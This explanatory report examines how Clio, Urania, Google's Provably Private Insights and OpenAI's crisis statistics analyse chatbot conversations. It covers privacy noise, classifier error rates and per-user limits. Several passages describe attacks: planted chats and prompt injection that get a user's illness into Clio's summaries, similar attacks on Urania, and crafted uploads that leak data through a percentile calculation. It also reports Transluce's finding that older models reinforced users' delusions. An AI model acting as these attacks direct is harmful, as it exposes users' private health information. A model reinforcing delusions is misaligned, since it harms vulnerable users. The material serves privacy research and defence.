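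The sizes of open-ended clusters are unreliable too. If Claude words its summaries of similar requests differently, Clio may split one topic across several clusters, and it may also combine several small topics into one. About 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each counts towards a single cluster. Because cluster boundaries change from run to run, Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common something is. It recommends counting with fixed-answer questions and using the open-ended clusters to illustrate what kinds of conversation the counts include.

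Fixed-answer questions depend on their wording as well. Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten public conversations, and at first Claude agreed with the human labels only 56 percent of the time. They rewrote the questions until it agreed every time. Even with ten correct answers out of ten, the true error rate could be about a quarter, and it could be higher still because the team tuned the wording on the same ten conversations. The next test, on 10,000 conversations, checked whether the answers were spread across the categories. That can catch a question that always gets the same answer, but a model that answered at random would pass.

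Shao and colleagues find that people engage more actively with Claude's output as the stakes rise, and the Oxford group finds that warm replies are more common with positive users. Both links should also be read with caution because Claude judged both sides of each comparison from the same conversation. If a long, careful exchange makes a task look more important to Claude, some of the first link could come from how Claude reads the conversation rather than how people behave.

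### Nobody outside can open the chats

A researcher could catch these errors by reading a few dozen of the conversations, but nobody in the pilot had access to them. Anthropic concedes that this makes mistakes in a question's wording hard to detect. Its own staff rephrase their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. An error that produced believable descriptions would have been much harder to spot. METR had a better check for its main measure, because it could compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with recorded times from an earlier study of software developers. The two correlated.

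The Census Bureau can't show anyone its confidential records either, but users could compare its test files with the 2010 tables, and their complaints led the bureau to change the final settings.

Anthropic's closest equivalent was a trial run on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The three groups could see Clio's answers, read the conversations behind them, and revise their questions before the real run. But WildChat comes from different people using a different product. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The census files were a closer match because they described the same counties and towns as the real tables would.

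Census users could also check the data against their own knowledge. A county official knows roughly how many people live in the county, but nobody has an independent figure for how many Claude users are frustrated.

The Bureau ran its final settings twice, which let outsiders tell recurring errors from chance ones. Anthropic could likewise cluster one sample twice and publish both versions, so that researchers could see which clusters appeared in each. However, a second set of counts for the same conversations would give an intruder more figures to subtract from one another. In its threat model, Anthropic dismisses attacks that combine several studies because each study draws its own random sample, but it says it would reconsider if it ever ran more than one study on the same sample.

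## Google's systems that add noise to summaries of AI use

Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy hard to apply to Clio because most of Clio's output is text. In 2025 Google researchers got around this difficulty with Urania, which groups conversations, adds noise to the keyword counts for each group, and only then has a language model write descriptions from the keywords alone. A second Google system, Provably Private Insights, publishes only noisy counts and also hides the conversations from Google.

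### From a conversation to five keywords

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, set out the steps. The bus driver who wanted help with a letter about her multiple sclerosis would pass through them like this:

1. A model sums up her conversation in a sentence of at most 20 words, and another program turns the sentence into an embedding, as in Clio. The instructions don't tell the model to leave out names or places, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it.
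2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, with noise that limits the influence of any one conversation. Hers joins the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and drops the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
4. It draws a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster. For each one, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania counts the picks, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
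5. A model receives those keywords, and nothing else from the conversations, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.

The driver's illness can appear in the description only if it is on the list and its noisy count is among the highest in her cluster. The list itself could expose someone if it included a word that only one user typed. Urania therefore either builds the list from words in the conversations whose noisy counts pass a threshold or takes it from a public collection of chats.

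Because of the five-keyword cap, one conversation can raise at most five counts by one each. At the same epsilon, each count therefore needs about five times as much noise as it would if a conversation could raise only one count. If the keywords get an epsilon of 4, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 1.7. At an epsilon of 1, it is about 7.

### Why the last step is safe

The model that writes the descriptions adds no noise, and it may be careless. The guarantee holds anyway. The probability that Urania publishes a given description is a sum over all the sets of keywords that could lead to it:

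Pr(description) = Σ Pr(keywords) × Pr(description given keywords)

The driver's conversation affects only the first factor, because the model treats the same keywords the same way whether or not she took part. If her conversation makes no set of keywords more than twice as likely, it can't make any description more than twice as likely either.

Urania's total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, the size test and the keywords. The epsilon for keywords doesn't grow with the number of clusters, since each conversation belongs to only one cluster. Clustering also needs a tiny allowance, called delta, for the chance that the epsilon limit fails.

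The model that writes Urania's descriptions never reads a chat, which rules out the prompt injection that the attack on Clio used to get the illness into the description. Planted text can still mislead the model that picks keywords, but it can only affect which words, up to five, that model chooses from the list for the attacker's own chat.

Urania's noisy size test also weakens the attack. In Clio, the dispatcher knows he has succeeded if his cluster of planted chats appears. With the same minimum of 50 and an epsilon of 1 for Urania's size test, the cluster would appear about 73 percent of the time if the driver's chat joined it and 27 percent of the time if it didn't.

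In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Google's account for general readers, Knop and Liu (2025) write that the guarantee makes it "impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data". That claim is too strong, because differential privacy only limits how much more likely a revealing description can become, and a large enough epsilon permits almost anything.

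### How many topics Urania kept

Anthropic hasn't published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy they called Simple-Clio. It groups conversations without noise, about 150 to a cluster, and a model describes each cluster after reading a sample of its conversations. They ran both systems on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The total epsilon in the table includes 1 for the size test and 1 for building the keyword list. "Topics kept" is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found. For the last column, a language model saw a conversation with both systems' descriptions of it, in random order, and chose the better one.

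| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Total epsilon | Topics kept | Urania's description preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania kept 91 percent of the topics. Liu and colleagues label the last row "high privacy", although its epsilon is five times the maximum that Nissim and colleagues suggested as a rule of thumb.

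Much of the damage came from the clustering. As the noise grew, the algorithm found fewer usable centres, and some were so far from any conversation that their clusters were empty. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to about 300 in the last. Between the first two rows, the number of clusters fell by only 11 percent, but the share of topics kept fell by 36 percent. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they can't tell which from their tests. Rare topics are the most likely to be lost, since they form the smallest clusters and their words are the least likely to be on the list.

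The keyword list also matters. At the second setting, a list that a language model drew up from the conversations raised the share of topics kept from 46 to 59 percent. With a list from public chats, which uses none of the privacy budget, the share was 51 percent.

The preference results look much better, but they don't measure how many topics a system keeps. The model that chose between the descriptions saw one conversation at a time, so a system could lose 92 percent of the topics and still win most of the comparisons. Both systems' descriptions were also poor, each averaging below 1.4 when a model scored them separately from 1 to 5. Knop and Liu report that the model preferred Urania's descriptions up to 70 percent of the time, but they don't report these scores.

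The paper's examples show what the descriptions lost. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A question about extracting the last character of a file went into a cluster on software development, version control and educational resources. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice such losses more than a language model does.

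They also tested privacy in 200 runs, each on about a hundred invented conversations. Half the runs included one sensitive medical conversation, and an observer tried to identify those runs by looking for a published description that resembled it. The observer scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania at an epsilon of 21, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection". But with 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. The attack was also too weak to do much against Simple-Clio, the unprotected system. The mathematical proof is a better reason to trust Urania, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the epsilon.

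### Planted chats against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. The attacker could abstain, and the table gives the share of the attacker's answers that were right.

| Models running the system | Urania, epsilon 25 | Urania, epsilon 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

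The noise can put a disease into a description when nobody in the cluster has mentioned one, so a dispatcher who reads "lung cancer" can't tell whether it came from the driver's chat or from the noise. At an epsilon of 25 he would be wrong about half the time or more, so he might do as well by guessing from her symptoms.

The team made the attack easier by leaving out the size test and using a keyword list that contained every disease in the data. A list of 200 general keywords would rarely include an uncommon illness. But the team reports only how often the attacker's answers were right, not how many patients he answered for, so the number exposed could be small or large.

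Epsilons of 25 and 50 are very large. At 25, a publication may be up to 72 billion times as likely with the driver's chat as without it, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. The attacker's errors came from the noise in this particular version, and a cleverer attack might make fewer of them. At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who starts with 47 equally likely diseases would have at most about a 14 percent chance of naming the right one, however many chats he planted.

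Annamalai and colleagues chose such large epsilon values mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy rating, and say that real deployments don't typically use them. But an epsilon of 25 is close to the settings in Urania's paper, where the system kept the most topics at 17 and the privacy test used 21. At an epsilon small enough to give a strong guarantee, Urania would have lost most of its topics, at least on that data.

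### Thirty chats from one person

All of Urania's guarantees apply to a single conversation at a time, so they weaken for heavy users. If Urania analyses thirty chats in which the driver mentions her illness, and "multiple sclerosis" is on the keyword list, she alone could add thirty to that keyword's count. The size test doesn't prevent this because it counts only conversations, whereas Clio checks the number of people too.

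The formal limit weakens in proportion to the number of conversations. A limit of ε for one conversation becomes 30ε for thirty, so an epsilon of 14 becomes 420. Even an epsilon of 1, which is strong protection for a single conversation, becomes 30, larger than the smaller of the two budgets in the attack.

Liu and colleagues say this openly and leave per-user protection to future work. Knop and Liu are less careful. They define epsilon as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions" and say the noise ensures that Urania selects only keywords common to several users. The proof doesn't support either statement for someone with more than one chat.

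Protecting a whole user requires capping each user's contribution. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that in Urania a heavy user affects the clustering as well as the later counts, so the system would have to control contributions at every stage. Razeghi's alternative replaces clustering with a list of concepts that the analyst fixes in advance. Each text gets a total weight of at most one, spread over a few of these concepts. The system adds up each user's weights and scales them down if the total exceeds the cap. With a cap of three, the driver's thirty chats would count as three.

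The system then adds noise in proportion to the cap, and a language model writes a report from the noisy totals. A separate program rejects any draft with a claim the totals don't support. Razeghi tested the per-user version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations. The method finds only concepts on the list, and it undercounts subjects that a few people raise repeatedly.

### Two million requests for images

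In November 2026 Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study that used Urania to analyse 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make or edit images. The total epsilon was at most 0.04 per conversation, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4 percent more likely.

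One reason the figure is so small is that the team analysed a random sample, and an attacker can't be sure that a particular chat is in it. If each conversation enters the sample with probability q, an epsilon of ε inside the sample becomes

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

for the whole population. With a sample of one in a hundred, an epsilon of 1.6 would shrink to 0.04. Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't give their sampling rate in the privacy accounting, so a reader can't work out how much noise the counts contain.

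This study also produced much more specific clusters than the earlier tests, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". The amount of data probably helped, since the roughly 800 clusters could hold about 2,500 conversations each on average, and noise equivalent to a few conversations hardly matters in a group of that size. The team dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

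The study was worse at finding unexpected trends. Staff kept only the recreation clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs, so the published set of viral uses can't include a trend that nobody had noticed. Nobody could check the labels against the conversations, and the researchers treat their results as directional. The privacy protection still applied to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who edited family photos in many conversations had less protection than someone who did it once.

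### Keeping the transcripts from Google

Urania protects people from readers of the published summaries, but Google still has access to the conversations. Provably Private Insights removes that access. Google first used it for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording notes to themselves, reminders or business meetings, and something had to read the transcripts to find out.

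*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system processes a portion of the transcripts from people who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The phone encrypts each transcript before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service holds the decryption keys inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also prove to the phone which program it is running. The key service releases a key only to the programs on the list, which run in the same kind of hardware.

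Inside the system, a small language model called Gemma reads each transcript and assigns it to a category. The system wipes the model's working memory after every upload so that nothing carries over to the next. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise to the totals. Google's developers see only the noisy totals.

Google has published the source code, and outsiders can check that the published code is the code that runs. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public log of the approved programs and the rules attached to uploads, including the epsilon and the number of times the system may use each upload. A phone refuses to send anything if the key service or the rules are missing from the log. Outsiders can therefore check how Google treats the transcripts without its cooperation.

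People still have to trust the chip makers, who Cheu and colleagues assume aren't colluding with Google. The system also doesn't protect against side channels, which are clues such as how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is. In the presentation *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Google engineer Tandon notes that there are known attacks on current hardware. The protection against Google is therefore strong but, despite the system's name, not mathematically proven. Differential privacy on the published totals is a separate safeguard that doesn't depend on the hardware being secure.

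The developers can change the question as often as they like, because the system adds noise to the total whatever they ask the model. Even if they asked it to look for one particular person's illness, any given count would be nearly as likely if that person had never used the app.

### Uploads from an attacker

The designers assumed that some uploads might be fake. Google plans to offer an optional minimum number of devices per category, but Cheu and colleagues warn that fake uploads could defeat it, as planted chats can defeat Clio's minimum. They consider the device minimum suitable only for those willing to trust the operator.

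They also give an example of a subtler leak. The system has to limit how many categories one upload can add to, and it can set the limit automatically at the 83rd percentile of the data. If it calculated this exactly, an attacker could plant 82 uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two, and mix in Alice's. Hers would be the 83rd of 100, so the limit would be one if her upload fell into one category and two if it fell into both. The attacker could work out the limit from the amount of noise in the results, and so learn whether Alice's upload fell into the second category, which might be embarrassing. The system therefore adds noise to the calculation of the percentile too.

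Google's documents differ on whether the privacy guarantee applies to each user or each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 per user for their chart of Recorder topics. Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so a customer who wants per-user protection must schedule uploads carefully. The two descriptions are consistent if each phone uploads once in the period the chart covers. Google intends to make the system combine one person's uploads, for example all those from the same week, before adding noise.

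### Noise on a tally and noise on text

Provably Private Insights produces a tally of categories with no descriptions. A tally can show that many people record business meetings, but it can't reveal a pattern that the developers' question doesn't cover. Clio found a spam network through a cluster that nobody had asked for, and the same requests might appear only under "marketing" in a tally.

Google's systems can still find some new categories. Cheu and colleagues describe one mode in which the analyst supplies the categories and another in which the system takes them from the data. Tandon illustrates the second with a model that labels transcripts "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter". The system releases the first two labels and withholds the third because too few people have transcripts with that label.

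Taking labels from the data reduces accuracy. A label's appearance alone reveals that somebody said something of the kind, so the publisher has to withhold rare labels. With a list fixed in advance, the publisher can print a noisy count for every category, including the empty ones. If each person adds to only one category, the noise on each count is the same whether the list has five categories or fifty. Under the formula Urania uses for its keyword list, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, a label taken from the data appears only if its noisy count exceeds 11. If each conversation can contribute five labels, the threshold rises to 55.

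Urania has to add noise at several stages before it can publish a summary. Clustering is especially hard to do privately because the algorithm has to find the groups itself and describe each group's centre with hundreds of numbers, while hiding the influence of every conversation.

The Census Bureau knew every area and every combination of race, age group and housing type before the 2020 count, so it used none of its privacy budget to find out what to count. At an epsilon of 19.61, its county totals were off by about two people on average, while Urania, at an epsilon of 17, lost more than a quarter of its topics. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much more damage noise does when the categories also have to come from the data.

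Even when the categories are fixed, the added noise is small relative to the count only for large groups, as the small census blocks show. Tandon reports that Recorder's batches contain around 100,000 inputs, so a category that few people use would still have a large relative error. Larger batches would help, but the protected hardware is slow, and Google currently runs only small models in it. Google hopes to move the work to faster chips and eventually run private clustering like Urania's there, which would let it identify open-ended topics in transcripts it can't read.

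## OpenAI's counts of rare crises in ChatGPT conversations

A tally of conversations is only as accurate as the model that classifies them, whether or not noise is added for privacy. Some errors hardly change the result if a quarter of all messages are about writing, but if one user in several hundred is in danger, the people flagged by mistake can outnumber the real cases.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares:

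| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

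ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the shares into about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' technology use at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that a small percentage of hundreds of millions can still be "quite a few people", MyJoyOnline reports. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put weekly users at over 900 million but did not update the crisis shares.

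### How OpenAI produced the percentages

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should and shouldn't reply. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations in real traffic that fitted the descriptions. OpenAI's post gives no margin of error for the resulting shares and no accuracy figures for the system.

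OpenAI says the shares are uncertain because these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can have a large effect on the result. It expects its estimates to change as it refines the definitions, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these. If next year's share were 0.10 percent instead of 0.15, a reader couldn't tell whether fewer people were in danger or OpenAI had changed its definition.

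Expert judgement isn't a fixed standard either. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI published no equivalent figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is in crisis, and the shares depend on that judgement.

OpenAI's investigators originally looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and didn't search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

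### A million chats with 1,500 real cases

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it has to accept some false flags to catch a useful share of the real cases.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's system. Of a million chats, 1,500 (0.15 percent) come from people planning suicide. A classifier catches 90 percent of these chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

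| | Real case | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only about 12 percent of the flags are correct. A company that published the flagged share as its estimate would report 1.13 percent, more than seven times the true figure.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If a single flagged message were enough to count its sender, wrongly flagging one message in 10,000 at random would count 0.26 percent of users, more than OpenAI's total of 0.15 percent. So either the system makes extremely few false flags, or a second check removes most of them, or OpenAI corrected the total afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say which in its post. Tech Policy Press'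 *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the wider gap in knowledge partly on the companies' "intentional opacity".

Correcting the total is simple in principle:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the illustration, the corrected estimate is (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.15 percent. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the company believes the rate is 1 percent, the estimate comes out at 0.26 percent when the true rate is 1.1 percent, and at 0.04 percent when it is 0.9 percent. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 chats from users who weren't in crisis.

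Reading 500 of the flagged chats would take much less work and would give the number of correct flags to within about a quarter. But these are the chats that users would least want a stranger to read, and reading them would give no information about the 150 people the classifier missed, whose chats make up one in 6,600 of those it didn't flag.

### Missed people and false alarms

A false flag distorts a published total but doesn't affect the person who wrote the chat unless the company acts on it. ChatGPT can send safety notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, and in February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified. An alert system as accurate as the classifier in the illustration would send seven false alarms for every correct one. Some of the false alarms would be about people who were writing a novel or grieving for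 a friend.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this kind of miss.

Some distress never appears in a chat. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's chats with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Among people above the usual threshold for depression, 5.7 percent of conversations were about mental health, rising to only 6.7 percent in the two weeks before the questionnaire. The share for everyone else was 3.1 percent. Because most of what people with symptoms type is about something else, even a classifier that made no mistakes would undercount people in distress.

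False flags also complicate OpenAI's estimate that recent changes had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. If most of the conversations it flagged were false flags, that figure would mainly describe replies to people who were not in danger.

Tests on invented conversations avoid this problem because the tester knows what each one contains. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing models. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult cases. Older models such as GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of the relevant conversations, and the newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data about real mental health chats to make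 the simulated users more realistic. Researchers can use simulations to study how a model treats someone in crisis without exposing real people, but not to count how many people are in crisis.

### Two definitions, 23 times apart

The choice of definition can affect a count more than any error in applying it. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes a study in which McBain and colleagues used one classifier to score 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. Mental health conversations made up 0.21 percent of the total when the researchers counted only those in which an identifiable real person sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90 percent when they counted any conversation with mental health content, whoever it concerned.

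The higher figure may be of little use. In a sample of 370 conversations labelled by people, the classifier flagged 87 percent of those about mental health and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest. At that false-flag rate, it would flag about 5 percent of the whole collection even if no conversation had any mental health content. The narrow definition flagged only 0.21 percent of all conversations, so its false-flag rate can't be 5 percent. The accuracy figures probably describe the broad definition, or the 370 were harder to classify than average.

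In the labelled sample, 67 percent of flags were correct. Given those catch and false-flag rates, about one in ten of the labelled conversations must have been a real case. A larger share of flags will be wrong where real cases are rarer.

McBain and colleagues want companies to report separately on crises, requests for help in clinical terms, and everyday emotional conversation. OpenAI's suicide and psychosis figures count crises, so a headline that sets them beside a survey of teenagers with AI companions compares crises with everyday emotional conversation. Companies that search for harm also have a reason to define it broadly, as Anthropic did when it instructed Clio to prefer titles that describe harmful behaviour.

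### Fixed labels in the ChatGPT usage study

Chatterji and colleagues studied ordinary use, not crises, but their method shows how OpenAI protects users when it publishes usage shares. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and picked one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or had been banned, along with logged-out use and deleted conversations. A crisis count with the same exclusions would miss these minors and any crisis conversations that users had deleted.

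An internal tool called Privacy Filter first removes personal details from each message. A language model then reads the message and the ten before it, and chooses from a fixed list of labels. The topic list has 24 labels, grouped into seven categories. The most detailed list has 332 work activities and one label for unclear cases. The researchers never read a message, and their software doesn't display the text. To check the labels, they had people label a sample of WildChat conversations and compared the answers with the model's.

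If the sample included the bus driver's request for help with her letter, the request would probably add one message to the count for "Writing". Her illness can't appear in the results because no label mentions it. But fixed labels also miss topics that aren't on the list, as in Google's tally of Recorder transcripts, and none of the 24 topics is a mental health crisis. A message about suicidal thoughts might go under "relationships and personal reflection", which covers 1.9 percent of messages and includes planning a tenth wedding anniversary among its examples. OpenAI needed separate guides and a separate measurement to count crises.

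For a subset of about 130,000 users, the team also compared the labels with people's jobs and education. An outside company collected this information from public sources and kept it in a data clean room, which lets two parties run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six of the co-authors and then the outside company had to approve each query. The company released only figures that covered at least 100 users, so a group of 99 anaesthetists would appear to the researchers only as part of "medical professionals" or in a "suppressed" group. The study also withheld the shares of broad work activities that fewer than 100 users had asked about.

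### Noise in OpenAI's monthly data

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing data from the same classifiers under the name Signals. The first version covers 100,000 messages a month and adds noise with an epsilon of 2, which limits the effect of any single message. OpenAI has since released a third version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

At June 2025 traffic levels, the sample contains about one message in 800,000. At that rate, OpenAI's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of only two or three messages on each count. The low sampling rate also makes the per-message guarantee less of a weakness than it was for Urania, because someone who sends a thousand messages a month has about a 1-in-800 chance of having any of them sampled.

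Signals publishes no crisis category. If it did, and 0.05 percent of 100,000 sampled messages fell into it, the count would be 50, and random sampling alone would typically move that count by about seven. The noise added for privacy would be smaller than this sampling error, even before counting classifier mistakes.

### A language with 5,000 speakers on ChatGPT

In a language community with 5,000 weekly ChatGPT users, for example, a rate of 0.15 percent would mean that seven or eight people show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. A publisher with a 100-user minimum would withhold that figure. The community would need about 67,000 weekly users for the count to reach 100.

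If the publisher instead added noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 (an epsilon of 1), the typical error would be about 19 percent of the count, and the published figure would usually fall between 4 and 11. That is rough, but a health service could still learn from it that the community has a few such people every week. If the figure were published weekly, the total epsilon for someone flagged every week would reach 52 over a year.

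The 19 percent figure is based on a perfect classifier. The classifier in the first illustration would catch about seven of the real cases and wrongly flag 50 other people, so the count would be about 57 before adding noise. Almost all of the error would come from the classifier. The community would still fall short of the 100-user minimum.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English. But its ranking of the fastest-growing languages, led by Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, includes only those with at least a million active users. If OpenAI applied the same cut-off to crisis figures, they would omit a language with half a million users, even though about 750 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning in any week.

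### When the classifier is worse in one language

There is little published evidence on how accuracy varies by language. In Anthropic's 2024 test, Clio's accuracy was under three percentage points lower in Georgian than in English, which meant over 50% more mistakes. That test used broad topics, which are far easier to recognise than a veiled reference to suicide.

OpenAI's crisis post gives no accuracy figures by language, although its network of clinicians has practised in 60 countries. The instructions for its topic classifier include examples in English, French, Spanish and Italian, but none in Portuguese or Arabic, which OpenAI lists with Spanish as the leading non-English languages on ChatGPT. The classifier may still work as well in Portuguese and Arabic, since language models often handle languages for which their instructions give no examples.

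When a harm is rare, a small difference in classifier accuracy between languages would matter a great deal. If the classifier in the first illustration wrongly flagged 2 percent of chats in one language instead of 1 percent, it would flag 2.1 percent of them overall, and speakers of that language would appear nearly twice as likely to be suicidal as everyone else. If it caught only 60 percent of real cases because they talk about suicide indirectly, it would miss four times as many of those in danger. Both errors would recur every month in the same direction, so adding more data wouldn't remove them. The census undercount, which was larger than the privacy noise in most areas, is the same kind of error.

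A company could look for such gaps by having speakers of each language label real chats. But in the community of 5,000, a week yields only seven or eight real cases. If reviewers found eight and the classifier had caught seven, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47 percent to over 99 percent. Clinicians who speak the language could instead write hundreds of test conversations, so nobody would have to read real users' chats.
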